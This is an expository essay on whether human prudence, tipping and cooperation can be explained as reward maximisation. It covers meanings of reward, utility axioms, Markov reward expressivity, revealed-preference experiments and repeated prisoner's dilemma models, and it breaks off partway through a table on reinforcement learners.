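# Whether prudence and cooperation in human behaviour can be explained as reward maximisation

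## What it means to explain behaviour by reward

Reward theories of human behaviour explain people's actions by some quantity that those actions bring them, or brought them in the past. Depending on the theory, the quantity is pleasure, money, a signal in the brain or a number that represents preference. Such theories can easily explain why a thirsty man drinks. It is harder for them to explain why a person gives something up now when the return comes decades later or goes to somebody else.

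A 35-year-old worker puts a tenth of every wage into a pension he cannot touch for thirty years. A traveller finishes dinner in a town she will never see again and leaves a tip. The worker gives up things he would enjoy this month, while the traveller gives up money and gets nothing material in return, because the meal is over and the waiter will never serve her again.

The worker shows prudence, which means giving weight now to one's own later good, at a present cost. The traveller's tip is cooperation, which means acting at a cost to oneself in a way that benefits a partner or group. If she leaves it because the waiter was kind to her, it is also reciprocity, which means answering help with help and harm with harm. The tip is altruism in the behavioural sense, a costly act that benefits another. It is altruism in the motivational sense only if it comes from an ultimate desire for another's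 good, meaning a desire for that good as an end and not as a means to something else, and the act alone doesn't show whether she has that desire. In a 2013 review, Clavien and Chapuisat counted four senses of the term in the research literature, one of them purely biological, and traced a number of overstated claims about human altruism to loose use of it. Their behavioural sense is stricter than the one used here, since it also requires that the agent have no foreseeable way of getting a benefit back.

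### Five meanings of one word

The meaning of "reward" is even less settled than that of "altruism". *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) criticises the inconsistent use of "reward", "value" and "utility" across disciplines and between rival theories within a discipline. At least five meanings of "reward" matter for the worker and the traveller.

Pleasure is a feeling, such as the warm feeling the traveller may have as she leaves, while reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. A researcher tests for reinforcement by counting how often the behaviour occurs before and after the consequence is introduced, and need not ask about feelings. Biologists have found this kind of learning even in sea slugs.

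A learning signal differs from the reward a person receives. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent can improve its behaviour from rewards, centres on the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward predicted. If a diner expects a meal worth 6 on some scale and gets one worth 10, the error is +4, and it raises her prediction for next time. After enough dinners she predicts 10, gets 10, and the error is zero. A person can therefore keep receiving large rewards while the error stays at zero. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes midbrain cells that behave much as this error does, firing more when a reward is better than predicted, less when it is worse, and not responding when it is exactly as predicted. Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, adopts Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's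 definition of a reward as whatever triggers this sort of learning. In their example, a novice dancer's partner smiles after he gets a step right, and the smile is a reward if it triggers a positive learning signal in his brain. He need not have worked for it, as he would for a reward in the everyday sense.

Money, food, juice and other goods are rewards in the sense that an experimenter can hand them over and measure them. The amount of such a reward is not the same as its value to the recipient. Schultz reports that monkeys were indifferent between a gamble on juice and a guaranteed quantity larger than the gamble's average payout, so they were not maximising millilitres. Utility is a number assigned to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. It need not measure any feeling. Doubling every number and adding ten preserves the ranking of outcomes and of gambles, but it doesn't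 mean that the person has become twice as happy.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* recounts that Kent Berridge and other neuroscientists altered rats' brains and found that the drive to get something can be separated from the pleasure of having it. In addiction, this "wanting" can keep a person seeking a drug after the "liking" has faded, according to *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* (2026). One review of the brain literature, *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (2024), accordingly divides reward into pleasure, associative learning and motivation.

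The meaning of a term can easily change partway through an argument. Suppose somebody reasons that a traveller tipped, so tipping had the higher utility for her; that people pursue what rewards them; that rewards feel good; and that she therefore tipped for the good feeling. "Utility" at first only records which option she chose, but the conclusion is about her experience, for which the argument gives no evidence. Definitions in the scientific literature can invite this mistake. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* defines rewards as things that draw approach, produce learning, figure as positive outcomes of economic decisions and engage pleasant feelings, and it extends the definition to money. These four properties probably do go together for a hungry animal with food in front of it, but we would need evidence that they do for a woman tipping in a strange town. Schultz likewise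 moves from foods and money to subjective value inferred from choices, and then to a dopamine signal that codes this value. He supports these links with experiments, mostly on monkeys and rodents, but the experiments do not show what a diner is after when she tips.

The word "satisfaction" has caused similar confusion in philosophy. Anyone who desires something wants that desire to be satisfied, in the thin sense that they want the desired thing to happen. If the traveller wants the waiter to be better off, her desire is satisfied when he is. It does not follow that she wanted a feeling of satisfaction, which is a different thing to want.

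### From Hobbes to the reward hypothesis

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". In the 1780s, Jeremy Bentham narrowed that good to pleasure and the absence of pain, which he held to govern everything people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them arguably the only major philosophers to have endorsed outright the view that people act only for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* adds John Stuart Mill and Nietzsche, and describes the view as arguably dominant in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century.

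Psychologists then began to explain behaviour by what has happened to people rather than by what they seek. Edward Thorndike, who studied how animals learn to escape from puzzle boxes, proposed the law of effect, under which an animal comes to repeat behaviour that brought satisfaction in a given situation and to drop behaviour that brought discomfort. B. F. Skinner removed the reference to satisfaction and defined reinforcement by its effect on the frequency of behaviour. In economics, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of the 1940s made utility a number derived from consistent preferences between gambles, without assuming anything about feelings or learning. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling,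 Martin and colleagues, 2023) turns this hypothesis into a theorem about preferences.

The vocabulary stayed much the same while the subject changed from a motive to a history of training, and then to a pattern of consistent choices. An argument that worked for Bentham's claim may therefore not apply to von Neumann's.

### The motivational, learning and representation claims

The motivational claim is that people ultimately want reward and want other things only as means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the bar on Main Street makes the best one, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. The desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, because it depends on the belief about the bar. Such chains of desires have to stop somewhere, and the desires at which they stop are ultimate. Psychological egoism, the best-known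 form of the motivational claim, is the view that all of them stop at the person's own good. A single ultimate desire for anything else would refute it, whether that is a desire for another person's welfare, a desire to do one's duty, or a desire to see an enemy ruined.

Nobody observes ultimate desires directly, so the test has to separate the person's own reward from everything else she might want. The traveller's case counts against the claim if she would still tip while believing that nobody would know, that tipping would not make her feel good, and that she would feel no guilt if she kept the money. Few people ever believe all of that at once, which is a large part of why the question is hard to settle by experiment.

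The learning claim is that reward received in the past shaped the behaviour, whatever the person now wants. If it is true, people whose tips drew thanks and praise should tip more than people whose tips drew nothing, and the habit should weaken if all reinforcement stops. Behaviour that appears before anyone could have trained it counts against the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which children as young as fourteen months spontaneously helped a person who seemed to need it. This casts doubt on the idea that all helping comes from reward and punishment, but it has little bearing on tipping, because people tip only after learning the custom.

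In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote tried to infer the claim about motivation from the claim about learning. Behaviourist theories of the time held that people start with a few unlearned selfish drives, such as hunger and thirst, and acquire all their higher motives through reinforcement. Slote argued that if a desire to help others undergoes extinction, dying away once every primary reward for it has been cut off, then it only ever served the selfish drives. This inference looks too quick, because a desire might need reinforcement to persist even if the person never aims at reinforcement. In William James's example, a steamship burns coal throughout an ocean crossing, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

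The representation claim is that behaviour can be described as if it maximised some quantity. It is silent on feelings, aims and upbringing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles fit such a description exactly when they meet four conditions, which Bowling and colleagues set out:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
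- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome does not change which she prefers.
- Continuity: for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, there are odds at which she would as soon take a gamble on those two.

A clear breach of any of these conditions is evidence against the claim. If the traveller, in unchanged circumstances, prefers tipping five euros to tipping two, two to nothing, and nothing to five, then no set of numbers can represent her preferences, because the utility of tipping five euros would have to be higher than itself. A single tip is no such evidence, because a theorist who knows only that she tipped can always assign tipping the higher number. The claim is easier to refute when someone specifies in advance the quantity she maximises, or estimates her utilities from one set of choices and uses them to predict another.

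### One tip, several explanations

Imagine that the traveller's parents let her put the coins on the table when she was small and praised her for it, and that waiters have smiled at her ever since. By now she simply wants people who serve food to be decently paid. The learning claim is true of her, but the motivational claim is false. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose framework the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, allow for this case. They hold that reward-based learning can produce desires as well as habits, and that some of those desires may be ultimate desires for another's good. They concede that such a desire has a taint of egoism, since the person has it only because they benefited from it, but they still count it as altruism, which they call "non-classical".

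A second traveller comes from a country where nobody tips, so she has never been rewarded for tipping. Her guidebook warns that waiters here shame customers who leave nothing, and she tips to avoid the embarrassment. The motivational claim is true of her, at least for this act. The learning claim is false of her tipping, though she may well have learned her dread of embarrassment from past experience. A third diner wants only pleasure, so the motivational claim is entirely true of him, but he guesses so erratically at what will please him that his choices form cycles, which no utility function can fit.

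### A game and a discount rate

Researchers have mostly studied cooperation through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and earn points that convert to money. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
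|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 5 each | player 1, partner 6 |
| **Player defects** | player 6, partner 1 | 2 each |

A player who defects earns 6 points instead of 5 if her partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if her partner defects. Defecting therefore gains her one point in either case, but if both players follow this reasoning, each earns 2 when they could have earned 5. Her partner's choice affects her earnings far more than her own does, changing them by four points. Players who take turns exploiting each other also earn less than they would by both cooperating, since 6 and 1 average only 3.5.

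A player who cooperates in a single anonymous round is not maximising her points, but she may be maximising utility if she has social preferences, which depend on what others receive as well as on her own payoff. Suppose she values each of her partner's points at a fraction *w* of one of her own. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 5 + 5*w* to her and defecting is worth 6 + *w*. If her partner defects, cooperating is worth 1 + 6*w* and defecting is worth 2 + 2*w*. In both cases, cooperating is worth more when *w* is above one quarter. It then maximises her utility, even though defecting would still earn her more of the points in the table. This calculation does not show whether concern for her partner motivates her or is only a convenient description of her choices.

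For the worker, the corresponding tool is discounting, which means valuing a reward less the later it comes. Discounting is exponential when the rate is constant, so that a reward *r* arriving after *t* years has a present value of *r* × *d*^*t*, where *d* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.95, €1,000 in thirty years is worth about €215 today, the most the worker would give up now to secure it. Each further year of delay reduces the value by the same 5 per cent, so his preference between two dated payments never reverses merely because both have drawn nearer. It can reverse under hyperbolic discounting, which is steeper for near delays.

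The €215 is calculated as if a euro were worth the same to him at every age. This confuses money with utility, which is as easy to do with pensions as with tips. A retired man with no wage probably gets more out of each euro than he did at thirty-five. If so, saving makes sense even at returns that would look too low if we counted only the money.

### Which evidence reaches which claim

Records of choices can be used to test the representation claim, but little else unless the researcher has controlled the possible outcomes of those choices. Games played for money can show that people do not maximise their own earnings, but not whether those who cooperated enjoyed it, had learned to do it or cared about their partner. The studies useful for testing the learning claim follow behaviour over time as reinforcement starts, changes or stops, or look at children too young to have had much training.

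Testing the motivational claim calls for experiments in which participants can get each selfish reward more easily than by helping. The social psychologist Daniel Batson designed his experiments this way. In some conditions, a participant who only wants relief from the sight of somebody suffering can leave. Brain recordings are easy to over-interpret. Activity in a reward circuit while a person gives money away is evidence that giving engages brain systems involved in learning and valuation, but the same activity might appear in someone who gave for the sake of the feeling and in someone who wanted the recipient to have the money and saw them get it.

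## Formal results on which preferences a reward can represent

Mathematicians have stated the representation claim more exactly than the other claims. They take a person's preferences as given and work out which conditions those preferences must meet for a number to represent them. In this section, "reward" means such a number, attached to the events of a person's life.

### How preferences become numbers

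Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions were completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Suppose the 35-year-old worker prefers a comfortable retirement to a modest one, and a modest one to a poor one. Let the comfortable retirement have a utility of 1 and the poor one 0. Continuity means that there is some chance of the comfortable retirement at which he would be indifferent between gambling on the comfortable or poor one and taking the modest one for certain. If that chance is 80 per cent, the modest retirement has a utility of 0.8.

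By independence, we can then replace the modest retirement with this gamble wherever it appears without changing his preferences. He therefore values a fair coin toss between a comfortable and a modest retirement as much as a 90 per cent chance of comfort, since half of 1 plus half of 0.8 is 0.9. Every gamble on the three retirements reduces in this way to a single chance of comfort, and because his preferences are complete and transitive, they rank all those chances in one order.

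The theorem thus yields a utility for each outcome such that he always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it refers to.

### Rewards for a sequence of events

A retirement is a final outcome, but rewards are supposed to arrive one after another, so Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between histories. A history is a sequence of events, each consisting of something the person observes and what she then does. If her preferences between gambles on histories meet the four conditions, every history *h* has a utility *u*(*h*). We could then define the reward for a new event *t* as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, *u*(*h*·*t*) − *u*(*h*), where *h*·*t* is *h* followed by *t*.

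Bowling and colleagues call this solution trivial. The reward for today's event could depend on everything that has happened to her, and nobody with a limited memory could work it out. To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest event, they add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference.

The condition is easiest to follow when γ equals 1. Suppose a woman will spend next year in Rome or Oslo, possibly after a dull month in the office. With one coin, heads gives her the dull month and then Rome, and tails sends her straight to Oslo. A second coin swaps the cities, so heads gives her the dull month and then Oslo, and tails sends her straight to Rome. She meets the condition if she is indifferent between the coins, even if she much prefers Rome, because the chance of the dull month is the same and she doesn't mind which city it delays. When γ is below 1, the condition uses weighted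 coins, and γ measures how much the dull month weakens her preference between the two cities.

The main result follows in two lines. Let one of the two futures be *h* and let the other be empty, with a utility of zero. Indifference between the weighted coins then gives

*u*(*t*·*h*) / (1 + γ(*t*)) = *u*(*t*) / (1 + γ(*t*)) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*) / (1 + γ(*t*)).

Multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*), and writing *r*(*t*) for the utility of *t* alone, we get

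*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

The value of a history is the reward *r*(*t*) for its first event *t*, plus the value of the rest multiplied by a discount γ(*t*). Bowling and colleagues prove that such an *r* and γ exist exactly when the preferences meet all five conditions. The discount lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from event to event. When it is the same for every event, it is the fixed *d* of exponential discounting, and if it is 0 for some event, nothing after that event matters.

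### A favour on Monday and a request on Tuesday

Reciprocity does not fit this formula. Suppose a woman's neighbour either jump-starts her car or dumps rubbish in her garden on Monday. On Tuesday he asks to borrow her ladder, and his request looks the same either way. She prefers to lend it if he helped her and to refuse if he harmed her.

After help, lending has a total utility of *r*(help) + γ(help)*r*(lend), and refusing has *r*(help) + γ(help)*r*(refuse). The difference is γ(help) × [*r*(lend) − *r*(refuse)]. She prefers to lend, so this must be positive, and because γ is never negative, *r*(lend) must be larger than *r*(refuse). After harm, she prefers to refuse, so the same reasoning with γ(harm) requires *r*(lend) to be smaller than *r*(refuse). No values of *r*(lend) and *r*(refuse) can satisfy both requirements.

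Making Monday's help more rewarding does not affect the choice between lending and refusing, because the extra reward counts equally towards both. An earlier event can shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues show that, if γ may also exceed 1, their fifth condition is equivalent to a "memoryless" condition, under which a person who prefers A to B still prefers A to B after any given event.

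The condition also excludes the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting can produce. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, once the $100 is due, takes it rather than wait another day for the $110. If she would also take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, then adding a hundred-day wait to both options reverses her preference. Adding the same wait to both options cannot reverse a preference if discounts are never negative. A Markov reward therefore suits a worker who saves steadily better than one who keeps postponing saving until next year.

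We can fix the neighbour's case by adding a memory to Tuesday's observation. The woman then observes a request from somebody who either helped her or harmed her, and these are different events with separate rewards.

| | She lends | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Request from a neighbour who helped** | 1 | 0 |
| **Request from a neighbour who harmed** | 0 | 1 |

These rewards represent her preference exactly, but they merely restate it. The original theory wrongly predicted that nothing her neighbour did on Monday could reverse her preference on Tuesday. The repaired theory predicts that only the recorded act can. If the record may grow to include her whole past, the result is the trivial solution, which fits any preferences that meet the first four conditions. To rule out any of those preferences, the theorist must fix in advance what the record may contain. A theorist who allows a record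 of only the neighbour's last act would be wrong about a woman who forgives a single lapse after years of kindness.

In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) determines exactly how much memory a given set of preferences needs in a model of consumption over a fixed number of periods. He merges two pasts if the person's present circumstances are the same, any given plan for the future is worth the same to her after either, and both conditions still hold after any further event common to both. The result is the smallest record from which her preferences can still be evaluated step by step. The idea carries over to favours. Somebody who responds only to the last act needs to remember only that act, while somebody who keeps accounts needs a running balance.

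Haskell has to assume that people can rank lives with different pasts, such as the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one. Nobody can choose between pasts, so we could not observe that part of the ranking directly in people's choices.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Reciprocity is one of many goals that cause this difficulty. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined three kinds of task: a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a partial ranking of ways of behaving, and a partial ranking of sequences of events. They proved that Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but that each kind also includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

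In one type of counterexample, the right act in one situation depends on what the person does in another. For example, an aunt might see her nephews Amir and Ben in alternate months and want to give one a book and the other a ball, without minding who gets which. A ball for Ben must then bring more reward than a book if Amir gets a book, but less if Amir gets a ball. A reward that depends only on the present she is giving Ben cannot meet both conditions. As with the ladder, remembering the last present solves the problem.

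The other type concerns conduct in situations that never arise, and memory does not help with it. A man may want to be someone who would refuse a bribe, although nobody ever offers him one. The events of his life are the same whether he would refuse or accept, so any reward attached to events is the same for both dispositions. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that a person can prefer one way of behaving to another only because she eventually prefers the histories it produces. This restriction is sensible for most practical goals, but it excludes by definition anyone who cares about their own character apart from its consequences.

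### One number or several

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises an older objection to completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared at all. Suppose a daughter must choose between a post abroad and caring for her father, and finds neither option better. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary would make her prefer the post. If it does not, she isn't indifferent and has no ranking of the two. She will still do one or the other, so an observer who sees only her decision will record a preference she does not have.

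Abel and his co-authors also cite Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox, in which people's choices between gambles break independence, typically because they will pay extra for certainty. They advise checking which of the five conditions a goal breaks before writing it as a reward, but they do not recommend giving up rewards.

Bowling and colleagues answer the evidence of human irrationality by arguing that people may have coherent goals but pursue them badly. This is a fair defence of a hypothesis about goals, but it does little to help explain behaviour. If a person's choices can depart from her goals in any direction, they are no longer evidence that a reward represents those goals.

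Other critics accept that people maximise something but deny that it is a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote *Scalar reward is not enough* in reply to Silver and co-authors' "Reward is enough", which holds that maximising one reward can account for all intelligence. They object that a weighted sum of several goods can never favour certain compromises. For example, a man might have to choose between 10 units of career and no family life, 10 of family life and no career, or 4 of each. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extremes scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4, so a man who chooses the compromise is not maximising any weighted sum.

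He may still be maximising a single number. If we score each option by the smaller of its two amounts, the compromise gets 4 and the extremes get 0. The example counts against a weighted sum of the two goods, but not against other ways of combining them. However, if his career and family life build up over the years, the smaller of the two running totals is not a sum of rewards for separate events. To reward him event by event, we would have to include the totals in what he observes, which is the same repair we made in the neighbour's case.

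A strict order of priority is harder to represent. Somebody who puts loyalty before money in this way will not accept any sum for the slightest loss of loyalty, and uses money only to decide between equally loyal options. If both goods vary continuously, giving each option a single number cannot represent this order, because each level of loyalty would need its own interval of the number line, and there are too many levels for the intervals not to overlap. Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that a list of utilities, compared in order of priority, can represent preferences that meet every von Neumann-Morgenstern condition except continuity.

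Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended Hausner's theorem to sequences of events and found a simple case in which representing a preference takes two numbers instead of one. In this case, some outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Few people treat even grave harms this way. A father who would call his child's life priceless still drives her to the beach, accepting a tiny risk of a fatal crash for an afternoon's pleasure. The extension also keeps a memoryless condition, so neither a single reward nor an ordered list of rewards can express the preference about the ladder.

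Miura obtained a more permissive result in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). For any set of acceptable ways of behaving that involve no randomness, there is a Markov reward with several dimensions that picks out that set. This covers the example of the aunt's presents. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra freedom comes from breaking at least one of their conditions. The disagreement is then about whether preferences that break a condition still count as goals, which a theorem cannot settle.

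Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology and psychology. People have separate drives for food, water, company and relief from pain, and psychologists have identified ten distinct values across cultures, among them benevolence, security and hedonism. Vamplew and colleagues add that even if the brain converts these into a common currency, the exchange rates change with circumstances, since food is worth more to someone who is hungry. This does not rule out a single reward, which can depend on hunger as long as hunger is part of the person's observed state. They concede that pursuit of one overall objective could produce a creature with many internal rewards, as natural selection has done. But the creature itself is not trying to achieve reproductive success, the criterion for selection, so this concession does not show that people pursue a single reward.

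### When the claim rules something out

One objection to these repairs is that they make the representation claim empty. Suppose a mother has one sweet and two children, one of them called Ben. She does not mind which child gets the sweet, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. This breaks independence, because a gamble between two outcomes she values equally should be worth exactly as much as either. A defender of the claim can redescribe the outcomes as "Ben gets the sweet after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the sweet because I picked him", and her preferences satisfy independence again. But if the defender may redescribe outcomes without limit, no behaviour could count against the claim.

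Economists avoid this by fixing the description of the outcomes and then looking for contradictions between choices. If someone chooses A when she could have had B, she reveals a preference for A over B. A single choice, like the traveller's tip, cannot be inconsistent on its own, so the test needs several choices from overlapping sets of options.

Andreoni and Miller (2002) designed such a test for generosity in *Giving According to GARP*. Choices violate GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, if they reveal a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain of other choices, but the person also chooses B when she could have had A with some of her budget left over. With budgets like those in the experiment, a well-behaved utility function can account for a set of choices exactly when they obey this axiom.

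The participants were 176 students from economics courses. Each divided tokens with an anonymous fellow student under eight different budgets, or eleven in the last session. Tokens were worth different numbers of points to the giver and the recipient, so the price of giving varied between budgets. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision.

Two of the budgets show how a contradiction could arise. In one, a student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if kept and 1 to her partner if passed on. In the other, each was worth 1 point if kept and 3 if passed on. Suppose she keeps 5 tokens under the first budget, which leaves her with 15 points and her partner with 35. Under the second she keeps 35, which leaves her with 35 points and her partner with 15. Under each budget, she could have given both of them more points than they got under the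 other. For example, keeping 12 tokens under the first would have given her 36 points and her partner 28. No stable utility function that values points for both of them could produce these choices.

Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the revealed preference axioms, and for 14 of those an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation. Andreoni and Miller counted three students' violations as serious. To check whether the test was strict enough to be informative, they simulated 50,000 people choosing at random. In the sessions with eight budgets, 78.1 per cent of these random choosers broke the axioms, and with eleven budgets 94.7 per cent did. When the simulation drew instead from choices that real students had made, the figures were 76.4 and 85.7 per cent. The test was therefore easy to fail, which makes the students' consistency meaningful.

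The students were consistent in different ways. Forty kept everything, 25 gave both people exactly equal payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever got more points for them, which maximised the total. The other 100 fell between these patterns. Most of the students were not maximising their own money, and they were not all maximising the same quantity.

Andreoni and Miller also ran a harder test, using the estimated utilities to predict behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma experiment they had published in 1993. The estimates implied that between 6.25 and 22.4 per cent of choices would be cooperative, and the actual average was 20 per cent. This is modest support, because the range is wide and the calculation already used the observed likelihood of meeting a cooperator.

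The preferences were also less stable across settings than within one. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 per cent of their points when giving a point meant losing one, but Andreoni and Miller cite two other experiments with stricter anonymity in which people gave 9.2 and 15 per cent. They suggest letting utility depend on features of the situation, such as anonymity or the wording of the task. That is reasonable, but it raises the same problem as the woman's memory of her neighbour. If every new feature may change the utilities, we can't infer from people's consistency in one setting how they will behave in the next.

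### What the numbers leave open about motives

A student who always equalised payoffs may have cared about her partner, feared feeling guilty, or disliked inequality itself (inequity aversion). She may also have acted from what the economist Amartya Sen called commitment, doing what she thought was right whether or not it served her own welfare. Each motive could produce the same choices under all eleven budgets, and therefore the same utility function.

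Behaviour does not always determine even the pattern of rewards. Abel and Ho discuss a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which identifies changes to a reward function that leave the best course of action unchanged. In the pension example, ignoring discounting, suppose one worker cares only about his income in retirement. Another cares about it just as much, but also enjoys every euro that enters his fund and regrets every euro that leaves it, to the same degree. If both empty their funds by the end of their lives, the second man's extra pleasures and regrets cancel out however he saves, so the same saving plan is best for both. An observer could not tell from their saving which of them enjoyed watching the balance grow. The result depends on the regret, because without it the second man would do best to pay money in and take it out again as often as possible.

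We would learn more from a full ranking of gambles over histories than from the best plan, since in Bowling and colleagues' theorem the ranking fixes the rewards up to a choice of scale. But the rewards depend on what the theorist lets a history contain. In the basic version of the theorem, a history includes only what the person herself observes and does. If the traveller never sees the waiter again, a history in which her tip pays for his daughter's shoes is the same as one in which a thief takes it. This version therefore cannot represent a desire for the waiter's good that goes beyond what she will find out. Bowling and colleagues also prove a version in which histories contain the observations of an outside designer. If we let histories include how the waiter fares, the same mathematics can represent a traveller who wants him to be better off whether or not she learns of it.

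## Models in which reward maximisers come to cooperate

A theorist can always represent the traveller's tip by giving tipping the higher reward, but this does not explain why she tips. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) accept in *Reward is enough* that a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour. Their much stronger hypothesis is that abilities arise as by-products when an agent maximises a simple reward in a complex environment. For example, a squirrel that seeks only to minimise hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places.

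Silver and his co-authors explain social intelligence in the same way, by treating other people as part of one agent's environment. An agent that can predict and influence others will usually collect more reward, so a good maximiser will acquire social skills where success depends on them. Game theorists more often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Silver and his co-authors point out that a maximiser can do better than an equilibrium strategy by taking advantage of other people's mistakes. But the skills they mention, such as bluffing and hiding information, are at least as useful for exploiting people as for cooperating with them, and whether maximisers cooperate depends on what their partners do in return.

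In the first models below, a player's reward is her own points in a game. In the later ones, it is an internal signal that may differ from those points.

### Why a selfish player might cooperate

Suppose two players repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and her partner 1. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. This weight may be below 1 because she is impatient, the game may end after this round, or both.

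Her partner plays grim trigger, which means that he cooperates until she defects once and then defects forever. If she always cooperates, she earns 5 + 5δ + 5δ² and so on, which adds up to 5/(1−δ). If she defects now, she earns 6, and after that she can do no better than 2 a round. Cooperation therefore pays at least as well when

5/(1−δ) ≥ 6 + 2δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 5 ≥ 6 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/4. If she is perfectly patient and δ is only the chance of another round, a one-in-four chance is enough, even though such games last one and a third rounds on average.

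A more forgiving partner can also make cooperation worthwhile. A partner who plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. With this partner, cooperating loses her one point now but gains her four in the next round, because her partner's cooperation is worth four points to her. She does at least as well by cooperating when 4δ is at least 1, the same threshold as with the unforgiving partner.

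One quarter was also the weight *w* that an unselfish player had to put on her partner's points before she would cooperate in a single round. The two thresholds match because the unselfish player gives up one point so that her partner gets four, and the patient selfish player gives up one point so that she gets four later. Someone watching them cooperate round after round could not tell them apart, but if both knew that a round was the last, only the unselfish player would cooperate.

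For a selfish player, then, cooperation is a kind of prudence. How much a worker discounts future rewards determines both whether he pays into his pension and whether he benefits from staying on good terms with a colleague.

### Other equilibria and the last round

The grim-trigger calculation is a special case of the folk theorem. Under this theorem, if players in a game like this one care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more on average than she could guarantee herself. Here she can guarantee herself 2 points a round by always defecting.

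The theorem therefore allows some very unequal arrangements. Suppose Anna cooperates in every round and Bert only in every second one, and each will defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. Anna averages 3 points a round and Bert 5.5. If δ is about 0.64 or more, Anna does better to keep to the pattern than to defect, since defecting would leave her with 2 points a round from then on.

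Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If Bert will defect no matter what Anna does, cooperating earns her 1 point instead of 2 and doesn't change what he does later. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, mention the large variety of equilibria that repetition creates. This variety weakens the explanation, because long-run self-interest can account for Anna and Bert's cooperation but could have accounted equally well for their defection. A better test is whether cooperation falls as another round becomes less likely, and people do respond to that likelihood in experiments.

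The theory also predicts that players will defect in every round if they know which round is the last. Suppose Anna and Bert know that they will play exactly ten rounds. After the tenth, neither can reward or punish the other, so both defect in that round. Since nothing they do in the ninth can affect the tenth, they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If they don't know when the game will end, this argument fails because it depends on a known last round.

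The argument also works only if each player is sure that the other will follow it. If Anna thinks Bert will play tit-for-tat regardless, her best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns her 51 points, compared with 24 for defecting throughout. A little doubt about Bert's selfishness can therefore make a selfish Anna cooperate for most of the game.

### Learners that start without a strategy

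Anna and Bert worked out their strategies by reasoning. Researchers have also asked whether simple learners can learn to cooperate by trial and error. Such a learner keeps a table of values, one for each act in each situation. After every round, it moves the value of the act it just took a fraction of the way towards a new estimate, which is the reward it received plus δ times the value of the situation it is now in. This fraction is called the learning rate. If the old value was 10, the new estimate is 15 and the learning rate is 0.1, the value becomes 10.5. The learner usually takes the act with the highest value, but occasionally it explores by acting at random.

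In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) paired two such learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each remembered only what both had done in the previous round. When the learners rarely explore, each of three strategies can be stable if both adopt it. The thresholds in the last column come from applying the paper's formulas to the payoffs used above.

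| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only one cooperated | After both defected | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | defect | defect | defect | δ has any value |
| **Grim trigger** | cooperate | defect | defect | δ is above 1/4 |
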